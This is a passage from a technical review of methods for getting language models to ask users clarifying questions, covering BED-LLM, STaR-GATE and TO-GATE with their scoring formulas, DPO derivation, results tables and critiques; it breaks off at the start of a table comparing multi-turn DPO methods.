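In BED-LLM, $\theta$ can be anything a language model can write down, such as the name of an animal or a paragraph about someone's taste in films, so there is no fixed list of features. Each turn, the system writes a set of hypotheses about $\theta$, discards the ones that contradict earlier answers, writes some candidate questions, scores them and asks the highest-scoring one.

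It is hard to get good hypotheses from a language model. When Choudhury and colleagues asked one 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted the conversation so far, it kept giving the same few names, most often Vincent van Gogh. Language models also produce hypotheses that contradict earlier answers. Given that a person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini produced 15 candidates that included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

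BED-LLM addresses the first problem by asking the model for a varied list of hypotheses all at once and treating each as equally likely, whatever probability the model gives it. To address the second, it has the model estimate how probable each past answer would be if a given hypothesis were true, and drops the hypothesis if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. The remaining hypotheses stay on the list for the next turn, and the system generates more if there are too few.

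This filter is stricter than a proper update of probabilities, which would only make a hypothesis less likely after an unexpected answer. If a user misunderstands a question, BED-LLM may reject the correct hypothesis and will then reject it again at every later turn. This should be rare in Twenty Questions, where most answers are matters of fact. People describing their own tastes contradict themselves more often, as some of GATE's participants did about email addresses.

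For Twenty Questions, BED-LLM aims for at least 15 hypotheses and writes 15 candidate questions. The model sees the hypotheses while it writes and is instructed to find questions that divide them roughly evenly. For films, BED-LLM uses at least five hypotheses and eight questions, which the model writes without seeing the hypotheses.

Scoring follows the form of expected information gain that starts from the answers. For each question $x$ and each hypothesis $\theta_n$, the language model gives a probability for every possible answer. With $N$ hypotheses, the estimate is

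$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) \approx H\Big[\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid \theta_n, x)\Big] - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big[p(y \mid \theta_n, x)\big].$$

Fifteen questions and 15 hypotheses require 225 such predictions per turn. More hypotheses would make the estimate more exact, but they may not change which question the method chooses. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, five candidate questions ranked in the same order with 10 hypotheses as with 85.

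Expected information gain can also be calculated by starting from the uncertainty about the user. The two forms agree only if they use a single consistent set of probabilities, which language models do not provide. The probability of a particular user and answer together depends on whether the model generates the user or the answer first. Designers therefore have to choose which of the model's probabilities to rely on. Choudhury and colleagues rely on those for answers, because a model's uncertainty over a few multiple-choice options is more meaningful than its uncertainty over all the paragraphs it could write about a person.

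### Results in Twenty Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. They gave the questioner the category but not the list of targets. They gave the target to a separate copy of the model, which answered the questions.

The BED-LLM paper compares the method with simpler ones and with versions of BED-LLM that each lack one part. The table shows the percentage of targets identified by the end of the game, averaged over the six models.

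| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for the next question | 35.8 | 28.2 | 27.0 | 30.3 |
| Prompting with written reasoning first | 43.7 | 41.2 | 33.7 | 39.5 |
| Dividing the hypotheses as evenly as possible | 74.5 | 52.2 | 39.7 | 55.4 |
| BED-LLM | 85.5 | 74.3 | 52.3 | 70.7 |
| BED-LLM without the subtracted term | 76.2 | 54.7 | 42.0 | 57.6 |
| BED-LLM without filtering | 33.3 | 29.3 | 17.8 | 26.8 |
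| BED-LLM, with the language model picking the question | 50.2 | 35.3 | 30.2 | 38.6 |
| BED-LLM, trusting probabilities for $\theta$ instead of answers | 60.5 | 38.7 | 27.5 | 42.2 |

BED-LLM did better than prompting with every model in every category. Choudhury and colleagues put the average gain at 37.4 percentage points across five of the six models. Including Mistral-Large, which gained more than the others, raises the average to 40.4.

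The method that divides the hypotheses evenly achieves more than half of this gain. It uses BED-LLM's filtered hypotheses but assumes that each hypothesis gives one definite answer, and it beats prompting by 25 points. The full score, which allows for uncertain answers and subtracts that uncertainty, adds another 15. Nearly all of those 15 points come from the subtraction, since the version without it does only about 2 points better than even division.

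Without the filter, BED-LLM does worse than plain prompting, because the same calculation then chooses questions to separate hypotheses that earlier answers have already ruled out. The calculation also matters. When the language model was given the same candidate questions and picked the one it rated most informative, the success rate was only 38.6%. A model can evidently write a good question without picking it out as the best of the 15 candidates.

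Part of BED-LLM's advantage is that it finds the answer in fewer questions. When Choudhury and colleagues let one model, Qwen2.5-72B, play for up to 50 turns, BED-LLM stayed ahead throughout, but the gap narrowed because the other methods eventually solved the easier cases. Needing few questions matters a great deal for a system that elicits preferences, because few people would answer even twenty to get a book recommendation.

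The calculation makes BED-LLM slower than prompting. With Qwen2.5-72B, BED-LLM took about two and a half hours to play all 100 animal games, while prompting took 26 minutes. The version that relies on probabilities for $\theta$ took more than 41 hours.

The gains may also depend on the language model and the set-up. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) tested BED-LLM on animals and plants with two smaller Qwen models. With the 14-billion-parameter model, BED-LLM scored well below plain prompting on animals but was the best method on plants. Choudhury and colleagues had found a large improvement on animals with a model of only 8 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain the difference. Hartmann and colleagues were comparing BED-LLM with their own model, which was trained with an information-gain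 reward and cost less than a twenty-fifth as much to run.

### Film preferences, and answers from a different model

Twenty Questions has one correct answer and mostly factual questions, so doing well at it does not show that a system can learn someone's tastes. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also tested BED-LLM on film recommendations. They took 200 real people's film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and had OpenAI's o3 model summarise each person's taste in a paragraph. A language model then played a user with that taste. The questioner could ask five questions, each offering four specific answers and "none of the above".

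After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated each from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the paragraph. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of a prompted model, though Choudhury and colleagues describe prompting as a stronger competitor here than in Twenty Questions. The version of BED-LLM without the subtracted term did no better than prompting, which would be expected if many questions about taste have answers that are hard to predict even when the user's preferences are known.

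In some runs the questioner and the simulated user were different language models. This is a fairer test, because when the same model plays both parts, BED-LLM predicts the answers with the same probabilities that produce them, which no real user would match. With different models, BED-LLM still kept its advantage in Twenty Questions, and in the film test its advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families.

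A simulated user run on a different language model still differs from a person, because it answers from a paragraph that it can reread before every reply, while people may be unsure what they like. The film ratings also come from the simulated user rather than the MovieLens users, so they measure how well the recommendations fit o3's summary. OPEN's study had far fewer test cases, but real people answered its questions and made the choices that OPEN tried to predict.

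### Questions that only work together

OPEN and BED-LLM both choose the question that looks best for the next turn alone, so they can miss one that is useful only in combination with a later question.

Suppose an assistant is choosing a restaurant and wants to know whether the user likes spicy food. It could ask "Does your partner like spicy food?" and "Do you share your partner's taste?" Assume the user answers both correctly and the four combinations of answers are equally likely.

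| Partner likes spicy food | User shares partner's taste | User likes spicy food |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

If the assistant learns only that the partner likes spicy food, the first two rows remain, and the user likes it in one of them but not in the other. Learning only that the couple share a taste also leaves two rows that differ on whether the user likes it. Each question alone therefore has an expected information gain of zero about the user. But the two answers together leave a single row, so asking both questions gains one bit, which settles whether the user likes spicy food.

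The assistant could also ask, "Do you like spicy food?" Suppose people answer this correctly 80% of the time, perhaps because they have different ideas of what counts as spicy. The answer leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.28 bits. A system that looks one step ahead will choose this question, because the questions about the partner score zero. They still score zero when it chooses its second question, so it will ask the direct question again, perhaps in other words. If the errors are independent, the two answers agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. When they conflict, the assistant is back to even odds. The total gain is about 0.46 bits, less than half of what the two questions about the partner would have given.

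The gains of successive questions add up to the gain of the whole conversation, provided that the system calculates each one given the earlier answers. The total is 0 + 1 = 1 for the questions about the partner and 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46 for the direct ones. A one-step method compares only the first gains, so it chooses the direct question even though that sequence has the lower total.

The repeated question also shows that an answer can be informative without being useful. After one direct answer, the assistant's best guess is right 80% of the time. After two, it is still right 80% of the time: the 64% when both answers are correct, plus 16% from half of the cases where they conflict. The second answer gains 0.18 bits, which help the assistant judge how far to trust its guess but don't make it more likely to choose the right restaurant. If only the choice of restaurant matters, the second answer's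 value of information (defined in the first section) is zero.

Exact zeros like these are unusual. Couples often have similar tastes, so in practice a question about the partner would reveal something about the user, and a one-step method might well ask it. Twenty Questions also suits one-step methods, because a question that divides the candidates evenly and has clear answers gains close to 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no question can gain. But Zhao and colleagues cite a proof, from the related problem of searching for rare items, that choosing one step at a time can be arbitrarily worse than planning several steps ahead.

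Planning ahead is difficult because it takes so much computation. With 15 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, looking one question further means scoring 450 follow-up questions, and looking two further means scoring another 13,500. Choudhury and colleagues accept the one-step approach for this reason. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, describe a later system, CA-BED, that plans ahead by building a tree of possible conversations before it chooses a question. Another option is to simulate whole conversations in advance and train the model on the ones that turn out well. The model can then learn to choose questions based on what they could lead to, without working through the possible continuations while the user waits.

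## STaR-GATE: training on the best of ten simulated conversations

STaR-GATE simulates conversations with invented users, keeps the ones that turn out best and fine-tunes a model to ask similar questions. Andukuri and colleagues presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. The first half of the name comes from STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method in which a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Unlike an arithmetic problem, a request for a good book has no correct answer to check against, so STaR-GATE uses a substitute from a model that already has information about the user.

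### Questioner, Roleplayer and Oracle

The method uses language models in three roles. The Questioner is the model in training, and it has to ask questions to learn about the user. The Roleplayer plays the user from a persona, which is a written description of an invented person. The Oracle reads the same persona and writes the gold response.

| Role | Model | What it sees | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
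| Questioner | Mistral-7B-Instruct | The request, the user's name, the conversation so far | The questions and the final response |
| Roleplayer | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | The request, the persona, the conversation so far | The user's answers |
| Oracle | GPT-4 | The request and the persona | The gold response |

The Roleplayer is prompted to reply in under three sentences without answering the original request. The Questioner is prompted to ask a short, open-ended question and not to answer the request yet. Its prompt repeats this several times, partly in capitals, and includes a threat to charge it $2,000 for disobeying, which suggests that the untrained model tended to answer straight away.

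### From ten conversations to one training example

For each pairing of a request and a persona, the Questioner and the Roleplayer hold ten separate conversations of up to three turns, where a turn is one question and its answer. The Questioner samples its wording at random, so the conversations go in different directions. STaR-GATE then scores each conversation $s$ by

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s),$$

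where $t$ is the request, $g$ the gold response and $p_{\text{base}}$ the probability that the original, untrained Questioner gives it. The conversation with the highest score becomes a training example, and the other nine are of no further use.

Suppose Reece asks for a good book and the gold response recommends crime novels with a literary style. The scores below are invented and cover four of the ten conversations.

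| Conversation | What the Questioner finds out | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reece writes crime noir and loves classical literature | −262 |
| 2 | He is a semi-retired criminal profiler and likes vintage jazz | −271 |
| 3 | He wants something to read in the evenings | −294 |
| 4 | He prefers paperbacks | −305 |

STaR-GATE keeps the first conversation if none of the other six does better. Its lead of 9 over the second means that the gold response is about 8,000 times as probable after the first conversation as after the second. In a response of 200 tokens, however, this makes each token on average less than 5% more probable.

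Only the order of the scores matters. The first conversation would have been chosen even if it had led by only a tenth of a point, and if all ten had gone badly, the model would still have learned to imitate the least bad one. Each score covers a whole conversation, so the model also learns to imitate any pointless questions in the winning one. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) criticise STaR-GATE for not crediting individual questions. Their method, CIGAsk, compares the log-probability of the correct answer with and without each of the user's replies. TO-GATE keeps the single score per conversation but also learns from the worst of the ten.

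Scoring with the untrained model keeps the measure fixed. If each new Questioner scored its own conversations, the scores could rise only because training had made it more likely to write text like the gold responses.

After the selection, Andukuri and colleagues fine-tune the original model on the questions in the winning conversations, leaving the user's answers out of the loss. The new Questioner then generates the conversations for the next round. Each of the three rounds starts again from the original model, so improvements carry over only through the training conversations. The rounds alternate between two halves of the training data so that a Questioner doesn't generate conversations about requests or personas it has just trained on. Each half contains 12,500 pairings, so at ten conversations per pairing, one round requires 125,000 simulated conversations.

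The Questioner does not learn when to stop, because STaR-GATE fixes the length of each conversation in advance. It uses equal numbers of one-, two- and three-turn conversations so that the model does not overfit to one length. The score also doesn't account for the user's effort. Apart from the three-turn limit, only the instruction to keep questions "bite-sized" discourages the Questioner from asking for everything at once.

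### What the score rewards

Later researchers have used the same kind of score to train models to reason. *RLPR* (2025) rewards a model with the average probability of the tokens in a reference answer, given the model's reasoning. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, this score has a ROC-AUC of about 0.90, meaning that an answer humans labelled good outscores one they labelled bad about 90% of the time. A model trained to check answers had a ROC-AUC of 0.69.

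*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers dividing the log-probability by the length of the reference answer, so that long answers do not get lower scores just for being long. This would not change which conversation STaR-GATE selects, because all ten are scored on the same gold response.

*Checking the Checkers* also warns that these rewards give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently. The same applies to an equally good recommendation of a different book. Another weakness of STaR-GATE's score is that it credits the Questioner only for learning what the Oracle chose to mention, whether or not it was relevant.

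One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. Zara is an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. She sails, and exchanges letters with a stranger who sent a message in a bottle. When she asks how to prepare for a job interview, the Oracle sensibly tells her to review her research and check her internet connection. But it also mentions the letters and the sailing, although it was prompted to leave out irrelevant parts of the user's personality. A conversation that brings up Zara's sailing will make this gold response more probable, so asking about her hobbies can raise the score even though they are irrelevant to the interview.

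### Why the model also trains on its own responses

A Questioner trained only on questions loses the ability to answer. When Andukuri and colleagues tried this, the model asked Zara about her background, learned that she was an astrophysicist who wanted to emphasise her research, and then responded to her request for advice by asking how she planned to do that.

To prevent this, they want the Questioner's responses to stay close to those of the previous round. They express the aim as a penalty,

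$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{previous}}(r \mid t, s)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(r \mid t, s)\big),$$

where $r$ is a response. The KL divergence is zero if the two models respond with the same probabilities, and it grows if the new model gives a low probability to responses that the previous one would write. In practice they use a simpler procedure. The previous round's Questioner writes a response to each winning conversation, and this response becomes part of the training example.

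Training the Questioner on the gold responses instead teaches it to make up personal details. GPT-4 wrote those responses with full knowledge of the user, so they contain facts that never came up in the conversation. One model trained this way told Zara, who is not a writer and has no python, to use her skills as a writer and to practise her answers with "your pet python, Nimbus".

| Training examples contain | Score of the gold response | Win rate against the original model |
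|---|---|---|
| Questions and the model's own responses | Rises | Rises to 72% after two rounds |
| Questions only | Rises, to slightly lower values | Falls over the rounds |
| Questions and gold responses | Rises, to slightly higher values | Falls at first, then settles at 50% |

The score rises in all three cases, even for the model that can no longer answer, because the untrained model computes it from the conversation alone. It therefore measures what the questions elicit, not the quality of the final response. The version that invents a python scores highest, so anyone comparing the three by this score alone would choose it.

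### Data and results

The requests are the first 550 in an open dataset of questions to an assistant, ranging from which wine goes with steak to how to contact a member of Congress. GPT-4 wrote 110 personas, using examples from PRODIGy, a collection of character profiles. Andukuri and colleagues set aside 50 requests and 10 personas for testing and split the rest into the two training halves, each with 250 requests and 50 personas. Pairing every request with every persona in the same part gives 12,500 + 12,500 + 500 = 25,500 combinations, each with a gold response.

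On the test set, the gold responses became more probable with each round of training. The topic alone could explain this, since a conversation about job interviews could make any advice on interviews more probable, whoever the user is. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with the Roleplayer answering as a different, randomly chosen persona. The score rose here too, but stayed much lower. Some rise is expected because personas overlap. June, who owns a bistro and enjoys music, will give some answers that also fit Reece, who cooks and likes jazz. The extra rise with the right persona is evidence that the questions brought out facts about the individual.

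The win rate compares final responses from the trained and the original Questioner. Each has one conversation with the same user, with no selection from ten, and then responds to the request. GPT-4 reads the persona, the request and the two responses (in random order), writes a short comparison and names the response that suits the user better. The trained model's win rate peaked at 72% after two rounds. Each win rate comes from about 300 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points if the comparisons are independent. Dou and Liu retrained STaR-GATE as a baseline for TO-GATE and got a win rate of 73.83%.

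In Zara's case, the original model asked about the job and the company's culture, then gave her ten pieces of advice, such as dressing professionally and bringing copies of her résumé. The trained model also asked about her strengths and weaknesses. Zara said that she had trouble explaining her work in simple terms, and the model's response began by telling her to practise that. But the trained model asked about five things in one turn, so some of its advantage in this example may come from asking for more information, which a real user would have to type.

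The win rate was lower when another model played the user. It reached 65% after two rounds with Mistral-7B as the Roleplayer, and peaked at 62% after one round with Gemma-7B. These smaller models may play a persona less well, or the Questioner may have adapted to the way Mixtral answers. Andukuri and colleagues suggest training with several Roleplayers. Mixtral, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B all simulate users, so these tests don't measure how well the Questioner would do with people.

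The method may not need a stronger model as the Oracle. With Llama-3-8B in all three roles, the trained Questioner won 65% of comparisons after one round, and replacing the Oracle with GPT-4 raised this only to 66%. The researchers describe this as an exploratory analysis.

These results from 2024 show that the procedure could improve small Questioners, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A newer model that already asks good questions and uses the answers well may gain less.

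### Better questions or better use of the answers?

The trained Questioner both asks the questions and writes the final response, so its 72% win rate could come from either. In one ablation, a test that replaces part of a system to see what that part contributes, Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write responses based on the trained model's conversations. They compared these with the original model's responses based on its own conversations, so the two sides differed only in which model had asked the questions. The win rate peaked at 57% after two rounds and fell back to 50% after the third.

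| Who asks | Original model responds | Trained model responds |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% (by definition) | Not tested |
| Trained model | 57% | 72% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, which OPEN uses for comparisons, a win rate of 57% corresponds to a score difference of 0.28, and 72% to 0.94. By this rough measure, better questions alone account for about 30% of the gain, and the rest appears only when the trained model also writes the response.

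With 300 comparisons, 57% is about 2.4 standard errors above 50%, so the questions probably helped a little. The fall from 57% to 50% is less than two standard errors and could be chance, so it doesn't show that the questions got worse in the third round.

Andukuri and colleagues explain the result by saying that the original model never learned to use the conversation history. If so, good questions help little until the model has learned to use the answers. Testing the missing combination in the table, in which the trained model responds to the original model's conversations, would help to check this. If the trained model did nearly as well there, most of the gain would have come from its responses, and STaR-GATE would mainly be a way to train a model to write them. A result near 50% would mean that the improvement depended on both the questions and the responses.

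It is also odd that the responses changed so much. Training on the model's own responses was meant to keep them roughly as they were, and in the first round the original model wrote all the training responses. If the training had only kept the responses as they were, the two models would respond almost alike to the same conversation, and the ablation result would have been close to 72%. Perhaps the model learned to rely more on the conversation because every response in its training data followed an unusually informative one. It may also have learned a style that GPT-4 prefers. For example, the trained model's response to Zara addresses her by name and calls its suggestions "personalized". The judge does not see the conversation, so it cannot tell whether a response uses what the user said or just sounds as if it does.

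The gold-response score is still good evidence that the questions improved, because the trained model's way of responding cannot affect it. After these conversations, the original model assigned the gold responses a higher probability, but the responses it wrote were only slightly better. This can happen because the model always writes the most probable token in this test, and a small increase in probability will rarely change which token that is. In the invented example, a lead of 9 in log-probability raised the probability of each token by less than 5% on average, so the model's response may hardly change. Dou and Liu later found a similar divergence, in which the score still rose after the second round but the quality of the responses did not.

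Su and Healey (2026) tried to separate asking from answering in *Clarification Is Not Enough*. They fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about financial tables. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards they did so in about 70% of such cases. But even when they were right to ask, one model gave the correct final answer only 28% of the time and the other only 18%. Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is interpreting the user's reply. Their figures do not quite show this, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" if the model asked about the wrong thing, so some of the wrong answers must be due to bad questions.

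Using the same model to write every response avoids the problem. Bose and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write all the final responses from the preferences each method predicted. They scored the responses on a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is one based on the user's true preferences. A prompted 8-billion-parameter model scored between 18 and 31, depending on the subject. Their own method, CAPE, which chooses questions using correlations between people's preferences, scored between 77 and 87. So the elicitation method can matter a great deal when the same model writes the responses.

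However, GPT-4.1 scored between 72 and 82 when it asked no questions and was given only the population's average preferences. Much of what looks like personalisation can therefore come from knowing what people generally like. STaR-GATE's random-persona control checks for this in the gold-response score. The win rate had no such control, though GPT-4 could have judged responses that the trained model wrote after talking to the wrong persona.

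Researchers can also evaluate the questions directly, without the final response. M R and colleagues measured the share of details missing from a request that their assistant recovered by asking simulated users a fixed number of questions. Training raised this share by 50.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43.8 to 57.3). This shows that training can make a model's questions much better, but it does not establish where STaR-GATE's gain came from, because the training used a different reward.

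## TO-GATE: training on the best and the worst conversation

STaR-GATE learns only from the best of its ten simulated conversations. TO-GATE, which Dou and Liu presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, also learns from the worst. It keeps STaR-GATE's three roles and gold-response score.

Dou and Liu aim to correct two faults in models that train only on good conversations. Such models still ask irrelevant questions, because imitating a good conversation does not directly make a bad one less likely. TO-GATE therefore also trains the model away from the worst conversation. The second fault is that the conversation can mislead the model when it writes its final response. In their example, a model trained with STaR-GATE talks to a user named Lucy and then recommends lighter books than she likes. TO-GATE addresses this by giving the final response its own loss.

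### One loop of training

In the AAAI version of the algorithm, the first three steps below apply to each request-persona pair, and the remaining steps apply to the collected data.

1. The current Questioner holds ten conversations with the Roleplayer.
2. TO-GATE scores the conversations as STaR-GATE does, and keeps those with the highest and lowest scores.
3. The current Questioner writes a final response after each of the two.
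4. Supervised fine-tuning makes the questions and the response from the best conversation more probable.
5. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the reference model, against which the next step measures changes.
6. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the questions and response from the best conversation more probable relative to those from the worst.
7. The loop starts again with new conversations from the updated Questioner.

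In the invented example for STaR-GATE, the table shows four of Reece's ten conversations. If those four include the best and the worst of the ten, TO-GATE would train towards the conversation that revealed his noir novels and away from the one that established only that he prefers paperbacks. It would discard the second-best conversation, even though that one also went fairly well.

STaR-GATE starts every round from the original model, whereas TO-GATE continues from the model that the previous loop produced. TO-GATE also replaces the reference model in every loop. DPO penalises drift from the reference, but this only limits drift within one loop, so the Questioner can move far from its starting point over several loops.

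### Where the DPO loss comes from

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out to simplify an older procedure, in which developers collected human judgements of which of two outputs was better, trained a separate model to predict those judgements as a reward, and used reinforcement learning to find a policy that earned a high reward. DPO trains the policy directly on the judged pairs.

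The derivation starts from the same goal as the older procedure. Given an input $x$, the policy $\pi$ should produce outputs $y$ with a high reward $r(x,y)$ without drifting far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts. The policy that achieves this maximum has a known formula:

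$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The partition function, $Z(x)$, is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and their rewards are 0.3 and 0.1. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the best policy produces the better output 88% of the time. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the penalty is heavier, and the best policy produces the better output only 60% of the time.

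Computing $Z(x)$ for a language model would mean adding up a term for every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by rearranging the formula to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, which OPEN also uses, the probability that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both outputs respond to the same $x$, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. With $y^w$ for the better output and $y^l$ for the worse, the loss to minimise is

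$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The log-ratio gap $\Delta$ is how far the model has shifted towards the better output, compared with the reference. At the start the model and the reference are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Training reduces the loss by widening the gap, and it makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

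In TO-GATE, the gold-response score replaces the human judge and, as in STaR-GATE, only the order of the scores matters. Even if all ten conversations went well, training still pushes the model away from the lowest-scoring one.

The loss also controls only the gap, not the probabilities. A gap of 3 could mean that the log-probability of the good questions rose by 1 and that of the bad ones fell by 2, or that the good fell by 2 and the bad by 5. In the second case, the model has become less likely to ask either set of questions and more likely to ask something in neither conversation. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both probabilities falling in a small model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, the same order as in TO-GATE. The fine-tuning step in TO-GATE's next loop should push the probability of good questions back up.

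Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the pairs as the reference model. If that model is unavailable, they create a reference by fine-tuning on the better outputs, much as TO-GATE does. The two versions of TO-GATE differ in where the DPO pairs come from. In the June 2025 version, Dou and Liu sample conversations again after the fine-tuning and build the pairs from the second batch, so the pairs come from the reference model. The AAAI algorithm lists only one round of sampling, before the fine-tuning. Sampling twice fits the theory better, but it requires twenty conversations per pairing in each loop instead of ten.

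### The question loss and the response loss

TO-GATE applies the DPO loss twice, once to the questions and once to the final responses. With $t$ for the request, $q^w$ and $q^l$ for the questions in the best and worst conversations, and $o^w$ and $o^l$ for the responses that followed, the losses for one pair of conversations are

$$L_c = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(q^w\mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q^w\mid t)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(q^l\mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q^l\mid t)}\right]\right),$$

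$$L_o = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^w\mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^w\mid t)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^l\mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^l\mid t)}\right]\right).$$

The training minimises their weighted average over all pairs:

$$L = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,L_c + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,L_o.$$

Dou and Liu set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\lambda$ to 2, which gives the response twice the weight of the questions. Suppose that partway through training the log-ratio gap is 3 for the questions and 1 for the responses.

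| | Gap | Gap × $\beta$ | Loss | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 1/3 | 0.185 |
| Final response | 1 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 2/3 | 0.430 |
| Total | | | | | 0.614 |

A gap of 3 means the odds of the good questions over the bad ones are about 20 times those in the reference model. But the question loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.554, because $\beta$ is small. A gap of about 22 would be needed to reduce it to 0.1. At this point in the example, training pushes about 2.2 times as hard on the responses as on the questions, partly because of the weights and partly because the responses have further to go.

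The June 2025 version gives $\lambda$ as 0.33, although a comparison of settings in the same paper favours 2. The weight on the questions is $1/(1 + \lambda)$, so a $\lambda$ of 0.33 would put three quarters of the weight on them. A $\lambda$ of 2 gives a weight of 0.33, so Dou and Liu may have reported this weight instead of $\lambda$ by mistake.

### What the "summarizer" is

In TO-GATE, a single model, the Questioner, asks the questions and writes the final response. Dou and Liu call the two parts of their method the clarification resolver and the summarizer, and one table in the earlier version describes $L_o$ as the "summarizer module loss", but these are not separate components. The "summarizer" is the extra weight that training puts on the final response. If Reece asks for a book, that response is a book recommendation. TO-GATE does not write a digest of the user's answers or keep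 a preference profile for later use.

Dou and Liu also describe the weights as adaptive, but they set $\lambda$ to a constant before training, so it does not change with the conversation or with how well the model responds.

This loss may not correct the fault it is meant for. A response can go wrong because the model misreads a good conversation. Training against that directly would mean comparing two responses to the same conversation, one that suits the user and one that does not. TO-GATE instead compares responses to two different conversations, and it never scores the responses themselves. If the Questioner learned about Reece's noir novels and then recommended a space opera, that response would still count as the better one because it followed the better conversation. The worse response could be a sensible list of popular paperbacks, given that the Questioner had learned nothing more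 about Reece.

Another problem is that Dou and Liu write the probability of a response as $\pi_\theta(o\mid t)$, which depends only on the request. If they computed it that way, the model would learn to answer "Can you recommend me a good book to read" with crime novels, without asking anything first. Presumably the model sees the conversation when it computes this probability. But then the two responses have different inputs, so $Z$ is different for each and the two terms no longer cancel.

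### Can a series of questions count as one output?

The question loss has a related problem. DPO is derived for a single output that the model writes from start to finish. Dou and Liu apply it to a whole series of questions, $\pi_\theta(q\mid t)$, as if the model wrote them all at once after reading the request. But the user answers each question before the model asks the next, and in their own definition of the task, each question depends on all the earlier questions and answers.

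Part of this is easy to repair. A language model can calculate the probability of each question given everything before it, and the product of these probabilities can stand in for $\pi_\theta(q\mid t)$:

$$\prod_{j} \pi_\theta(q_j \mid t, q_1, a_1, \dots, q_{j-1}, a_{j-1}).$$

The probability of the whole conversation would also include the probabilities of the user's answers $a_j$. The user behaves the same way whichever model is asking, so these probabilities are the same for the trained model and the reference. They therefore cancel in the log-ratios, which makes the loss straightforward to compute.

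The derivation is harder to repair. The formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of each output by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the output is a conversation, this makes conversations with helpful answers more likely, and so makes the answers themselves more likely. Suppose Reece answers "Tell me about yourself" fully half the time, for a reward of 1, and vaguely half the time, for a reward of 0. With $\beta$ = 1, the formula raises the share of full answers from 50% to 73%. No Questioner can achieve that, because Reece decides how to answer.

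*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) identifies the error that this introduces when a model exchanges messages with something outside itself. Plugging the probability of a whole trajectory into the DPO loss leaves an extra term that depends on how random the outside messages are. The term is zero if the conversation so far determines the next outside message, as when a calculator returns a result. It is generally not zero for a user, because the same person can answer a question in different ways and the Questioner doesn't know which persona it is talking to.

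Chance also affects which conversations TO-GATE selects. Suppose five of the ten conversations open with "Which authors do you like?", which always leads to a score of 0.5. The other five open with "Tell me about yourself", which leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. The best conversation will open with "Tell me about yourself" 97% of the time, because only one of those five needs to score 1. The same is true of the worst conversation, because only one needs to score 0. The fine-tuning step then teaches the model to prefer the riskier opening, even though both openings have the same average score. The DPO step cannot correct this, because the opening question is usually the same in both conversations and its probability cancels.

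The derivation therefore does not prove that minimising the loss produces the best way of asking questions, though the loss may still work.

### How ETO, DMPO and SDPO handle several turns

Three earlier methods apply DPO to tasks with several turns, where an environment or a person responds between the model's outputs. Preference elicitation poses the same problem, though the methods were not designed for it.

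| Method | What it compares | Weight on each turn |
|---|---|---|
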